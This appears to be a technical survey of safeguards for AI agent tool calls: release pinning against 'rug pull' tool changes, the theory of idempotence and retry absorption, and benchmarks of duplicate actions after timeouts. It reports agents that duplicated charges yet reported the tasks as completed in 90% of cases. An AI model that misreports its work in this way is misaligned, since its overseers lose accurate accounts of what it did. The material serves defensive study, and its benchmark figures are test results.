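The verifier checks the second inclusion automatically. The first depends on the profile, a set of hand-written rules for how the analyser reads one tool's code. If the profile misses an effect, the verifier can approve a harmful call. L3M also computes an upper bound on the effects of a whole tool. Here the bound applies to a single call, so the verifier can reject version 1.3.0 for a call that omits `private` and accept it for one that sets `private` to true.

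### Evidence and costs

To compare policies, Kim and Kang formed two calls under GitHub 1.4.0, one with `private` set to true and one without the field. After both calls were approved, they retired 1.4.0, leaving 1.3.0 as the only release available. They ran each call three times under each policy.

| Policy | Safe calls completed | Repositories requested as public | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
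| Exact pinning (source only) | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Reject 1.3.0 for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Approve 1.3.0 for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

Formation-consistent dispatch was the only policy that completed the safe calls without letting a public one through. The experiment used only two calls, repeated three times, so it confirms that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how much approval work it would save in practice.

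The effect summaries are harder to get right. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles, each for one operation on one server, and applied them to 32 official releases. The analyser handled 29 without release-specific changes. In the other three, all from DBHub, the relevant code had moved to different modules, so the analyser stopped and referred them to a person. For GitHub and Azure, they built each profile from two releases, froze it and tested it on eight others, and all 16 worked. They chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so 29 out of 32 is not an estimate of the success rate for typical tools.

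A later addition checks whether a handler calls any function that the profile's author hasn't reviewed. It caught all 12 file, network and process calls that Kim and Kang inserted to test it. It doesn't detect a reviewed function used in a new way, so the effect summary has to cover that case.

The rule that authority can only shrink is more debatable. In one experiment, version 1.5.0 was a safe replacement for version 1.4.0. The call ran in all three trials when the host had captured the certificate for 1.5.0 while forming the call. When the same certificate arrived later, the gateway blocked the old call, and the model had to form a new one. The blocked call would have been just as private as the one that ran. Refusing it makes sense only if the approver cares about which code runs as well as what it does, as a company might for a `create_charge` handler that holds its payment credentials.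 Kim and Kang acknowledge that an organisation could instead approve any future release that fits the contract, which would avoid some repeat approvals.

Recording and checking a call took less than half a millisecond on one machine. The system added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call when spread across three virtual machines. With 32 calls at once, it completed 63% as many calls as an unprotected version.

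The organisational burden is probably larger. Someone has to register every release, write and review a profile for every tool that needs automatic successors, and put a guard on the only route to the effect. A user who connects to another company's server can't do this alone. The GitHub profile covers the handler only up to the request it sends to GitHub. The gateway could detect a change in the behaviour of the payment processor behind `create_charge` only if the signed record included the processor's version.

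### Explicit arguments and definition hashes

The simplest precaution is to have the model state important arguments explicitly. This works for GitHub's `private` field, but someone has to know which fields are dangerous, and both releases have to support them. Kim and Kang tried prompts that asked for explicit values. The model supplied safe values, but nine of the 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one whose schema the model had been given. A developer could also make `private` a required field, so there would be no default to change.

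Another option is to hash each definition and ask for approval again when the hash changes. Kim and Kang describe one such scheme, ETDI, which stores the version and hash of the definition the user approved. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* also hashes each tool's description and schema to detect "rug pulls", in which a tool changes for the worse after people have come to trust it.

Hashes are good at detecting edits to a definition, but they miss the Git, DBHub and OpenClaw cases. Harmless edits also change the hash. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in the description of `create_charge`, the user has to approve the tool again, even though every charge works as before. And if a host checks the hash only when it lists the tools, a load balancer can later send the call to an older copy.

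Hashing the program instead of the definition would detect the changes to the Git and DBHub handlers. It would still miss a change to the configuration or a feature flag, and on its own it can only stop a call, as exact pinning does.

### Versioned contracts

*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) checks each call against a stored, versioned contract. The idea is derived from OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services. Each contract records a hash of the approved OpenAPI file and the tool's name, permitted versions, required permissions, input schema and strongest permitted side effect. The gate runs ten checks and returns one of four decisions: block, hold for review, warn or allow. The host has to carry out the decision.

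Gupta tested the gate on 45 artificial cases. It allowed all ten safe ones and detected all 35 unsafe ones, blocking 29, holding three for review and warning about three. Schema validation alone detected eight of the unsafe cases. The average check took 0.18 milliseconds. However, the unsafe cases mostly break the gate's own rules directly, for example with a wrong tool name or a missing permission, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the code implements those rules. None of the cases tests the file hash.

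The gate compares the request with the contract and never examines the code that will run the call. It computes the file hash only at startup. When Gupta edited an OpenAPI file while the gate was running, the gate's decisions stayed the same until a restart. The side-effect check relies on what the request declares, and the gate skips it if the request declares nothing. As Gupta points out, a tool can keep its name, schema and read-only label while its backend begins to write records, and its calls will still pass. The GitHub call would also pass, because a request with only a name satisfies the schema whichever release receives it.

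### Drift in skill libraries

The same problem occurs in agent skills over months. A skill that was correct when someone wrote it may refer to a web address, a package version or a setting that has since changed. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a checker built for this problem.

SkillGuard first finds every reference to the outside world in a skill. A language model then classifies each reference as a dependency or a mere mention. For example, a version number in an installation command is a dependency, but the same number in a comment is not. SkillGuard checks only the dependencies, either against a list of known changes or against live sources such as package registries.

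This filter nearly eliminates false alarms. Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 599 cases, built from 49 real skills, in which nothing important had changed, and it raised no alarms. Automatic checks without the filter had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard did miss outdated cases. Given a list of known changes, it found 76% of them with the best language model and 24% with the worst. In a live check of 49 real skills, it found 12 of the 22 that Fan and colleagues had marked as outdated in advance. It also flagged two others, which looked like false alarms but later turned out to be correct.

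The results also help with repairs. A language model fixed 10% of cases in one attempt when the prompt said only that a skill was out of date, and 78% when it also identified the failed dependency. With a plain description of the change, the model fixed 60%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 78%.

SkillGuard works best when the outdated item, such as an address or version number, appears in the skill's text. In one breakdown by type, it found every changed address and version, but only 60% to 67% of changes to configurations, data formats and deprecated features. A skill that tells an agent to create a repository by name alone would be harder still to check, because it depends on GitHub's default for `private` without mentioning the field. SkillGuard would have to infer that dependency before it could check it.

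## What it means for a tool call to be idempotent

Kim and Kang's gateway controls which release of a tool may run a call, but it does not determine what happens when the call runs twice. Repeating an idempotent call does no harm when the repeat comes straight after the original. Over a network, other calls can run in between, and the retry can then overwrite a later change.

### Idempotence on state

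Let A be a call with fixed arguments, treated as a function from one state of the world to the next, and let A;B mean A followed by B. A is idempotent if

A;A = A

for every starting state. Any number of repeats in a row then has the same effect as one call. Setting a record to 10 is idempotent, but adding 10 to it is not.

`create_charge` is also idempotent when called with a key, provided the table of used keys counts as part of the state. The first call adds the charge and the key, and a second call with the same key changes nothing because the key is already in the table.

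Whether a tool call is idempotent depends on what counts as state. Writing the same text to a file twice leaves the same text but a later modification time, which most callers don't care about. Ignoring part of the state is riskier if another tool uses it. Suppose one tool marks an invoice as paid and adds one to a hidden counter, and a second tool freezes the account when the counter reaches three. The first tool looks idempotent to anyone who checks only the invoice, but a retry adds to the counter again and brings the account closer to being frozen. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) avoids this mistake by modeling every field that could affect the result of any later operation.

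People often confuse idempotence with five other properties. For each one, some call has the property without being idempotent, and some idempotent call lacks it:

| Property | Has it but isn't idempotent | Is idempotent but lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal responses | Add a row and always reply "OK" | Delete an entry, replying "deleted" and then "not found" |
| Determinism | Add 1 to a counter | Give an unassigned ticket to a random person |
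| Commutativity (A;B = B;A) | Add 1, paired with adding 5 | Delete an entry, paired with inserting it |
| Reversibility | Add 1, which subtracting 1 undoes | Overwrite a value with 10 |
| Exactly-once execution | Send an email through a server that discards repeated requests | Set a thermostat to 20 degrees, sent three times |

HTTP's DELETE request is also idempotent, even though a second DELETE commonly returns "not found". Thomson (2013) explained on the HTTP working group's mailing list that the guarantee covers only the final state of the resource. The `idempotentHint` annotation likewise refers to a tool's environment and not to its replies. An agent can therefore repeat a successful delete, receive an error and wrongly conclude that the delete failed.

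If a tool makes random choices, comparing the possible outcomes of one call with those of two can wrongly classify it as idempotent. For example, suppose a tool assigns a ticket to a random person on every call. The possible outcomes are the same after two calls as after one, but the second call can still reassign the ticket to someone else.

If an idempotent call A changes anything, no fixed call U can undo it from every state. Suppose one could, so that A followed by U, written A;U, changes nothing. Since A is idempotent, A;A;U = A;U. The left side equals A, because its last two calls cancel out, and the right side changes nothing, so A changes nothing. Systems such as L3M can still undo an idempotent overwrite, but only by saving the old value beforehand.

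Exactly-once execution limits how often an operation takes effect and usually requires a server that can detect repeated calls. In *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, Lee, Park and colleagues built a general mechanism of this kind for large storage systems. It makes each remote call take effect exactly once, even if the call runs more than once.

### Proving that a program is idempotent

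Engineers have been able to check idempotence automatically for about a decade in at least one setting, server configuration. Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha (2015) built *Rehearsal*, a verifier for the configuration language Puppet. A Puppet program, or manifest, lists the packages, files and user accounts that a machine should have. A background process reapplies the manifest from time to time to correct any changes, so reapplying it to a machine that is already correct should change nothing.

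Rehearsal works in three steps:

1. It translates each item in the manifest into a small program of file operations, such as creating a directory or copying a file. These programs have no loops, so they always finish.
2. It checks that the manifest gives the same result in every order that Puppet may use. The number of orders grows very quickly, so Rehearsal skips those that differ only by swapping items that commute, and it ignores files that only one item touches.
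3. It picks any permitted order, which gives a single program e, and uses an SMT solver to search for a file system on which e and e;e give different results. If none exists, the manifest is idempotent.

Without the second step, the third could give a false pass, because the chosen order might be idempotent when another is not. The search must also include some files that the manifest never mentions. For example, Rehearsal's delete operation works on a directory only if it is empty, so an unknown file inside can change the result. Rehearsal covers this case by adding a made-up file to each such directory.

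A tool built from idempotent steps can fail to be idempotent. One of the examples copies `/src` to `/dst` and then deletes `/src`. Repeating either step on its own does no harm, but the second run of the whole manifest fails because `/src` no longer exists.

A stranger example is a Puppet manifest that removes Perl and then installs the Go compiler, which at the time depended on Perl on Ubuntu. If both are present, removing Perl also removes Go, and Puppet does not reinstall Go because it had already recorded it as installed. The next run installs Go, which brings Perl back, so the machine alternates between having both and having neither.

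Shambaugh and colleagues tested Rehearsal on 13 real manifests, and each idempotence check took less than a second. An earlier prototype checked determinism by installing the items in real containers in different orders, which took several hours for manifests with fewer than ten items.

Rehearsal can be this fast because Puppet's items have well-understood effects. It can't analyse manifests with embedded shell scripts, because those scripts can do anything to the file system, and its package models miss files that installation scripts create. An agent's tool handler is more like a shell script than a Puppet item, so somebody usually has to model it by hand.

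### When the first attempt arrives late

The equation e = e;e describes a second run that starts after the first has ended. A retry after a timeout may not be like that. A logical operation is one intended action, such as setting a record to 10, and an attempt is one physical sending of it. As *RetryBench* (2026) points out, an attempt that times out may have failed before it ran, may have finished unseen or may still be running. The last case can go wrong even when every call is idempotent:

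1. The host sends A, which writes 10. The attempt gets delayed, and the host stops waiting.
2. The host sends A again. The record becomes 10, and a reply arrives.
3. The host sends B, which writes 20. The record becomes 20, and a reply arrives.
4. The first attempt of A finally runs, and the record goes back to 10.

The user wanted A;B, which leaves 20, but the server ran A;B;A, which leaves 10. The second A erased the effect of B, which the server had already acknowledged, and no call reported an error.

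The Model Context Protocol definition of `idempotentHint` is ambiguous. It states that repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect, but it doesn't mention other calls in between. Read strictly, the hint would be false for almost any tool that overwrites a value, because repeating a call after a different call has changed the value would change it back. Developers probably mean only that making the same call twice in a row has the same effect as making it once (A;A = A). That guarantee is too weak for a client deciding whether to retry, because another call may have run since the first attempt.

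### Retry absorption

The property that a client needs is retry absorption:

A;B;A = A;B

for every starting state. In words, a late repeat of A after A and B leaves the state as A and B left it.

One way to get it is for A to be idempotent and to commute with B. The late A can then move back past B and merge with the first:

A;B;A = A;A;B = A;B

But commutativity is a stronger condition than necessary. Suppose A inserts 10 under some name if nothing is there yet, and B does the same with 20. If the name is free, A;B leaves 10 and B;A leaves 20, so the two don't commute. A late repeat of A after A;B still changes nothing, because the name is taken. A rule based on commutativity would make B wait for the first attempt of A to finish, but a rule based on absorption would not.

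An SMT solver can check both properties. In this query, 0 stands for a free name:

```text
(define-fun A ((x Int)) Int (ite (= x 0) 10 x))
(define-fun B ((x Int)) Int (ite (= x 0) 20 x))
(declare-const x Int)

(push 1)   ; search for a state where A;B and B;A differ
(assert (not (= (B (A x)) (A (B x)))))
(check-sat)
(pop 1)

(push 1)   ; search for a state where a late A matters
(assert (not (= (A (B (A x))) (B (A x)))))
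(check-sat)
(pop 1)
```

The first search returns `sat`, with x = 0 as the counterexample. The second returns `unsat`, which proves absorption for every x.

The two properties give these answers for some common pairs:

| A | B | Commute? | Late A absorbed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 10 to x | Write 20 to x | No | No |
| Write 10 to x | Write 20 to y | Yes | Yes |
| Insert 10 if absent | Insert 20 if absent | No | Yes |
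| Insert 10 if absent | Delete the entry | No | No |
| Add 1 to x | Add 5 to x | Yes | No |

In the fourth row, a late insert restores an entry the user has deleted. Similarly, a late `create_charge` can repeat a charge once the payment processor has deleted the charge's key.

### Extending absorption to many later operations

An agent may do a lot of work before a late attempt arrives. Checking every possible sequence of later operations would be hopeless, but checking A against each operation separately is enough. Suppose that A;A = A, and that A;Bᵢ;A = A;Bᵢ for each of the operations B₁ to Bₖ. Then

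A;B₁;…;Bₖ;A = A;B₁;…;Bₖ

The proof is by induction on the number of later operations. With none, the claim is just A;A = A. For the next step, let W be the first k − 1 operations and assume that the claim holds for them, so A;W;A = A;W. Then:

1. A;W;Bₖ;A = A;W;A;Bₖ;A, because the assumption allows an extra A after A;W.
2. A;W;A;Bₖ;A = A;W;A;Bₖ, because A absorbs its own repeat across Bₖ.
3. A;W;A;Bₖ = A;W;Bₖ, by using the assumption again to remove the extra A.

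The second line applies the equation for Bₖ to the state that A;W produces, so absorption must hold for every state, not just the agent's starting state. Li notes that this is standard algebra. The same reasoning also covers a late attempt that lands partway through the sequence, since the attempt leaves the state unchanged and the remaining operations run as they would have without it.

The proof covers only the operations in the list. If another user, or a program that clears out old entries, can delete what A inserted, that deletion has to be on the list too, and A then fails the check. Li's checker therefore rejects any operation outside the declared list.

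### How a late write empties a file

The `write_file` tool in the Model Context Protocol's reference filesystem server violates the assumption we have made so far, that each call is a single step that either happens or doesn't.

The tool's definition has marked it as idempotent since November 2025. In the proposal that added the annotations, iqdoctor (2025) wrote that they would let clients understand "which operations are safe to retry". At least until version 2026.7.10, the handler, whose code is reproduced in Glama's *Write File*, replaced an existing file by writing a temporary file and renaming it over the old one. Renaming happens in one step, so a program reading the file sees either the old text or the new text.

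A drawback of renaming is that the result is technically a new file, which can break programs attached to the old one and discard some of its metadata. Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server* documents an unofficial variant that avoids this by emptying the existing file and writing into it, but an interrupted write can leave partial content. The official version that Li tested in November 2026 also worked this way but was still marked as idempotent.

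Emptying the file and writing to it are separate steps, and a late attempt can pause between them. In one of Li's tests, the file contained "BASE" and the agent wanted to write "AO":

| Event | File |
|---|---|
| The first attempt opens the file and pauses | BASE |
| The client stops waiting, but the attempt stays alive | BASE |
| The retry empties the file, writes to it and reports success | AO |
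| The first attempt empties the file and pauses again | (empty) |
| The first attempt writes its text and reports success | AO |

The file is temporarily empty even though the client has been told that it is written. Anything that reads the file during that time gets no data, and if the first attempt crashes during the pause, the file stays empty. If the first attempt finishes, a test that checks only the final file will pass.

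The problem is worse when another write follows the retry. This time, the first attempt pauses after emptying the file, the retry writes "AO", and a second operation writes "B-EXPANDED". When the first attempt resumes, it writes its two characters at the start of the file and leaves the rest unchanged. The file now contains "AOEXPANDED", which matches neither requested write.

Going back to renaming would prevent the empty and mixed files, but a late rename would still undo the second write by replacing all of "B-EXPANDED" with "AO". Both failures show that an idempotent call isn't always safe to retry. They don't show that the annotation is wrong, because writing the same text twice in a row does leave the same text.

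### Checking the steps inside a call

The algebra above treats each call as one step, so Li's checker does not use it to certify `write_file`. A second checker divides each call into its steps and tries every interleaving that keeps each call's steps in order and starts B only after the retry has reported success. It then checks every state from the last success report onwards, including those between the remaining steps of the first attempt.

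For `write_file`, the search is small enough to do by hand. The first attempt and the retry have two steps each, which gives six possible orders. Five are harmless, but in the sixth, both steps of the first attempt run after the retry has reported success. This order left the file empty in the test.

Adding the write of "B-EXPANDED" raises the number of orders to 15. Five of them, those in which the first attempt writes last, leave the wrong text. Four of these produce "AOEXPANDED", and the other produces "AO".

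A pass from this checker is weaker than a proof of absorption because it covers only one late attempt, one retry and at most one later operation. In the filesystem model, the write is only two bytes long. Someone also has to divide the handler into steps correctly, or the checker will miss failures that occur between them.

The check also affects what the client should do. When the retry alone can expose an empty file, holding back B does not help, so the client should wait for the first attempt to finish and use its result, which Li calls coalescing.

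### Testing the rules on real servers

Li chose six components from four repositories for the study: the reference servers for files, memory and Git, and servers for the document database Chroma, the browser tool Playwright and the data store Redis. The Redis tests never ran because the Redis backend wasn't available on the test machine. Li also tested Qdrant, a database for similarity search, without an MCP server in front of it.

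The tests delayed real requests and compared several rules for what a client should do while an earlier attempt might still be running. Some rules use a fence, which makes B wait until earlier attempts of A have finished. The tests ran each rule 15 times on Qdrant, covering five kinds of pair: conflicting overwrites, conflicting inserts, a delete after an insert, overwrites of different records, and overwrites with the same value.

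| Rule | Wrong final states | Fences |
|---|---|---|
| Retry if idempotent, never wait | 5 | 0 |
| Always wait | 0 | 15 |
| Wait unless A and B commute | 0 | 9 |
| Wait unless B absorbs a late A | 0 | 6 |

These counts are close to what the algebra predicts. If each pair ran three times, the absorption rule should require waiting only in the six runs with deletes or conflicting overwrites. The commutativity rule should also require waiting in the three runs with conflicting inserts. Never waiting should have caused errors in six runs, but in one of them the late attempt arrived too early to do damage.

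Absorption's advantage comes entirely from the inserts. In the Git tests, which had none, each rule caused three waits in nine runs. The waiting that absorption saves in practice therefore depends on how many of an agent's tools insert things only when they are absent, which Li didn't measure.

The real servers produced the predicted failures. With no waiting, a delayed `git_add` ran after an acknowledged `git_reset` and staged the change again. A delayed update to a Chroma document also overwrote a newer one. With the absorption rule, neither server ended in a wrong state.

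The memory server had no failures in its nine runs. Li paused the first attempt while it held a lock, so the retry couldn't overtake it. Pausing the attempt before the server takes the lock might give a different result.

A tool can reply before its effects are finished. Li used Playwright to click a button on a test page that saves a record five seconds later. In all three runs, the tool reported a successful click before the record existed. A client that waits for the reply can therefore move on before the write happens.

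As a cross-check, Li ran 156 complete histories through Porcupine, an existing program that tests for linearizability. A history is linearizable if every call could have taken effect at a single instant between its start and its reply. Porcupine rejected only six histories when it treated each attempt as a separate operation, but 20 when it treated attempts of the same logical operation as one. Those 20 were exactly the histories that Li's own checks had marked as wrong. The 14 additional histories look like ordinary overwrites unless the checker can identify repeated writes, and equal arguments alone aren't enough to identify them.

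These results show that the failures can happen in real software, but not how often. Li picked the components and operations because they seemed likely to reveal something, and three of the six come from one repository. All the tests ran on a single Windows machine, without a language model, and Li wrote all the formal models by hand. The file and memory servers had already influenced the design of the step-by-step checker, so the Git and Chroma tests are better evidence that it works on new cases.

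### When the first reply never comes

Waiting for the first attempt works only if its reply eventually arrives. In another 27 runs on Qdrant, Li let the first request reach the database but suppressed the reply for good. Each of three rules handled nine runs:

| Rule | Finished correctly | Finished with a lost update | Left unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry if idempotent, never wait | 6 | 3 | 0 |
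| Wait unless B absorbs a late A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Always use the first attempt's result | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Absorption is most useful here. In six of the runs, the client could prove that a late attempt would change nothing, so it retried A and went on to B without knowing what had happened to the first request. A client that always waited for the first result was just as safe but never finished.

In the other three runs the operations conflicted, and the absorption rule stopped after A and reported the safety of B as undetermined. Client-side analysis can't settle those cases, because the client can't find out whether the first attempt is still on its way. The tool has to either detect that the late attempt is a repeat or refuse a write based on an outdated version of the record.

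## Why retries duplicate actions and what a tool must offer to prevent it

Suppose the host sends `create_charge` for Ana's 50-dollar May invoice without an idempotency key, and stops waiting before any reply arrives. The request may be absent (it never ran and never will), committed or still in flight, and the host can't tell which. If the request is absent, the host has to resend it to get the invoice paid, but resending it in either of the other cases charges Ana twice.

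The host can list Ana's charges and retry only if the May charge is missing. This prevents a duplicate if the charge has committed and the list is up to date. But if the first request is still in flight, the list looks the same as it would if the request had never arrived, so the host retries and may charge Ana twice.

### Why reading first is not enough

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a separate study from the one on retry absorption, proves that no better way of reading solves this. Suppose a write that is not idempotent and accepts no key times out at t₀. It either never runs (the absent world) or runs at t₀ + δ (the late world). The read lag, λ, is the time a committed change takes to show up in reads.

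Suppose a recovery policy bases its actions only on what it observes, and always completes the task in the absent world within time T. Then it produces a duplicate in the late world whenever δ > T + λ. The proof is short:

1. In the absent world, only a second request can complete the task, so the policy sends one by t₀ + T.
2. In the late world, the original request hasn't run by then, so every read so far has returned the same data as in the absent world.
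3. The policy has the same information in both worlds, so it sends the second request in the late world too.
4. The original request then runs at t₀ + δ, and the task happens twice.

If the policy makes random choices, the same argument applies to each possible sequence of choices. The proof needs only δ > T, and the read lag adds a margin.

The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the policy is, so it applies to better models too. A policy can avoid duplicates if it is allowed to leave some tasks unfinished, for instance by stopping to ask a person. It can also wait, if it knows a bound Δ on how long a request can stay in flight. A single read at t₀ + Δ + λ then shows whether the request took effect, but few services publish such a bound.

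### How an idempotency key works

A handler for `create_charge` that keeps its own ledger could process keys like this:

```text
begin transaction
  look up the key
  if the key is new:
      save the key and arguments, add the charge, save the reply
  else if the arguments differ from the saved ones:
      cancel and refuse the call
commit
return the saved reply
```

The handler has to save the charge and the key to the database in one transaction. If it saved the charge first and crashed before saving the key, a retry would charge Ana again. The database must also reject a duplicate key, in case two copies of a request arrive at once. If an outside payment processor makes the charge, the local transaction doesn't cover it, so the handler has to send the key to the processor and rely on it to do the same check.

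Li also proved that keys are sufficient if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The client can then send the request with the same key until it gets a reply, and the action happens exactly once. At least one copy of the request takes effect because the client keeps trying until the service acknowledges one, and no more than one does because every copy carries the same key, including any that the network delivers twice.

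The service must also still have the key stored when a request arrives. *RetryBench* uses a contract in which keys last 24 hours and protect only requests with the same operation and payload. A key can't protect an earlier attempt sent without it. The 24-hour limit means that safety again depends on timing, since a request in flight for 25 hours could still charge Ana again. But a day is long enough for most networks, and the client doesn't have to wait for it to pass.

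### How agents behave after a timeout

Li built a benchmark called LIMBO to measure how much of this problem agents solve by themselves. It simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injects twelve kinds of fault. A hidden ledger records every effect, and a duplicate counts even if the agent later refunds it. Nine models and three commercial agent programs produced 25,930 graded episodes.

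When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated it in just 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. The same frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes when the original request was still in flight, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

The last figure depends little on the model. The agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to suspect a problem, so only an idempotency key on the first attempt can help. All eight models in the pooled results had rates of 74% or 75%, which mostly reflects how many of the tools in those episodes accepted keys.

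Models did differ when the request was in flight, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In 123 episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and every one of these episodes ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had waited the length of the documented read lag, counting from the error. But the lag starts only when the original request commits, and the agents couldn't know when that would happen.

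Agents can duplicate more writes when they are able to check whether a write went through. Frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of non-idempotent writes that they could read back, compared with 13% of those they had no way to check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew whether the write had gone through.

Li then changed the tools so that all eleven non-idempotent kinds of write accept an idempotency key, up from two in the original version, and the tool descriptions mention it. With four models, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For requests in flight it fell from 61% to 9%, and for double deliveries from 74% to 7%. The agents used keys in 98% of episodes without any reminder in the prompt.

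The remaining duplicates occurred when agents omitted or changed keys. Among retries of requests in flight, 432 reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries caused duplicates. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both caused duplicates. `create_charge` would be safer if its schema required a key, since the agent then couldn't omit it on the first attempt. The host could also assign one key to each intended charge and, on a retry, substitute it for whatever the model supplies.

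The agents rarely noticed their mistakes. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

These rates depend on faults that Li injected, so they don't show how often real agents charge people twice. The tasks also ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Removing that instruction raised duplicates for requests in flight from 58% to 71% in a matched comparison, so agents with ordinary instructions would probably do worse. Li added the version with keys on every write after registering the original plan, but the drop is large and consistent with the proof.

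### How long a client would have to wait

LIMBO also measured the downside of waiting before a retry. Software around the agent delayed each retry until a set time after the original request, then checked whether the action had already happened. The original request was in flight for either exactly 90 seconds or a random time between 40 seconds and two hours. A test counted as a success if the task finished with no duplicates.

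| Approach | Success, 90-second delay | Success, random delay | Average episode, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

If a service guarantees that requests never stay in flight for more than a minute or two, waiting before a retry works well. It did better than keys here because agents sometimes left the key off the first attempt. Without such a guarantee, even an hour's wait wasn't enough. The 84% depends on the distribution of delays that Li chose, but any fixed wait will fail for requests that take longer.

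### Verify-before-retry wrappers

Many developers can't add keys to a service that somebody else runs. They can put a wrapper around the tool that checks for the effect before every retry. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe one that works as follows:

1. It sends the call, with a key if the tool accepts one.
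2. If the response is ambiguous, it waits briefly and runs a verifier, a read-only check written for that particular action.
3. If the verifier finds the effect, the wrapper reports success.
4. If the verifier finds that the effect is missing, the wrapper sends the call again with the same key.
5. If the verifier can't tell, the wrapper waits and checks again, up to a limit.

The wrapper was tested on two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, with 25 runs in each condition. At the highest fault level, it reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. All customer runs were also completed with the wrapper, compared with 64% without it.

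The comparison makes the wrapper look better than it is, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to omit keys. A current frontier model checks before retrying anyway. When Li tried the same approach in LIMBO, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate stayed at 77%, GPT-6 Sol's fell from 79% to 78%, and that of the weakest of the four models rose by three points.

In a separate test of the wrapper's parts, checking without ever retrying did about as well as the full method (20% duplicates against 28%). There were so few runs that the difference could be chance, but the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from not retrying.

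The wrapper computes each key from the agent, the action, the arguments and a time period. Two identical purchases in one period therefore count as one, and a key that the host recomputes after a crash may differ from the original. The host should instead create a random key for each intended charge and save it before sending the first request.

A wrapper can also make an agent less likely to ask for help when it should. Li tested a more elaborate wrapper that told the agent it would verify before repeating any identical call, although it could detect requests in flight no better than the model could. With this wrapper, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of episodes with requests in flight, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%.

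### When a retry is justified

Counting duplicates rewards an agent that never retries, and counting finished tasks rewards one that gambles and gets lucky. *RetryBench* instead applies a rule to the decision itself. A retry is justified if

a valid key protects it, or the original attempt has ended without an effect in every world that fits the evidence.

If a call to `create_charge` times out and the list of charges is empty, the original call may still be in flight, may have committed without appearing in the list yet, or may have failed. Retrying without an idempotency key duplicates the charge in the first two cases. It is unjustified even in the third, because the agent could not have known that the call had failed. Retrying with the original call's idempotency key is correct in all three cases.

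The benchmark also tests whether models choose the right key. The prompt stated the contract in full and gave the original key, and most versions added a second key unrelated to the request. When the prompt labeled this extra key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried correctly in 10 of 40 cases, used the wrong key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", it retried correctly in 39 of 40. Two other models in the same family, Sol and Terra, were right every time.

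This result is narrow because Luna ran with its reasoning turned off and had only one decision to make. Still, it shows that a label in the agent's context can undo the benefit of a handler that processes keys perfectly. The `create_charge` definition, which describes the key as "a reference for your records", could lead to the same kind of mistake.

### Preventing duplicates without learning the outcome

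Even if no duplicates occur, the host may be unable to determine whether Ana has paid. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separated these two problems by crashing an agent's runtime at chosen points. The complete runtime gives each action a stable identity, so that the target system can reject repeats, and records the action in a ledger before sending it. After a crash, the runtime queries the target system to find out what happened, a step called reconciliation.

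Across 200 crashes and repeated requests, the complete runtime never repeated an effect. Three simpler runtimes without protection against repeats each repeated an effect in 117 cases. When Xu removed only reconciliation from the complete runtime, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the effect, the runtime couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

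This result is partly due to the runtime reporting the outcome of an unfinished action as ambiguous and not sending the request again. Li's proof assumes that the client keeps sending the same key until it gets a reply. If the target returns the original result for a repeated key, as payment services often do, the client can also learn the outcome by retrying. A target that only discards repeats needs a separate status lookup.

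Another of Xu's tests shows that a tool can prevent duplicates without keys by checking a precondition. When replies were lost or delayed, the simpler runtimes repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never a change of case status. The status tool required the case to be in a particular state, and the first change made that condition false. `create_charge` could similarly take Ana's expected outstanding balance from the agent and refuse the charge if the real balance differs.

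The protection made execution slower, with the complete runtime handling about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. The complete runtime also did not mark an action as finished unless it had saved evidence of it, so when Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. These results come from tests on one machine at a time, using 24 constructed cases replayed thousands of times and a target system that Xu also built.

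### What the interface has to expose

Keys and status lookups solve the same problem in different ways. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes the problem as operational ambiguity. Two histories h and h′ are ambiguous if the agent observes the same thing after both, but no action is safe after both:

observation(h) = observation(h′), and safe(h) ∩ safe(h′) = ∅

An interface can remove the ambiguity by giving the agent different observations in the two cases, as a reliable status lookup does. It can also leave the observations the same and make a retry safe in both cases, as an idempotency key does.

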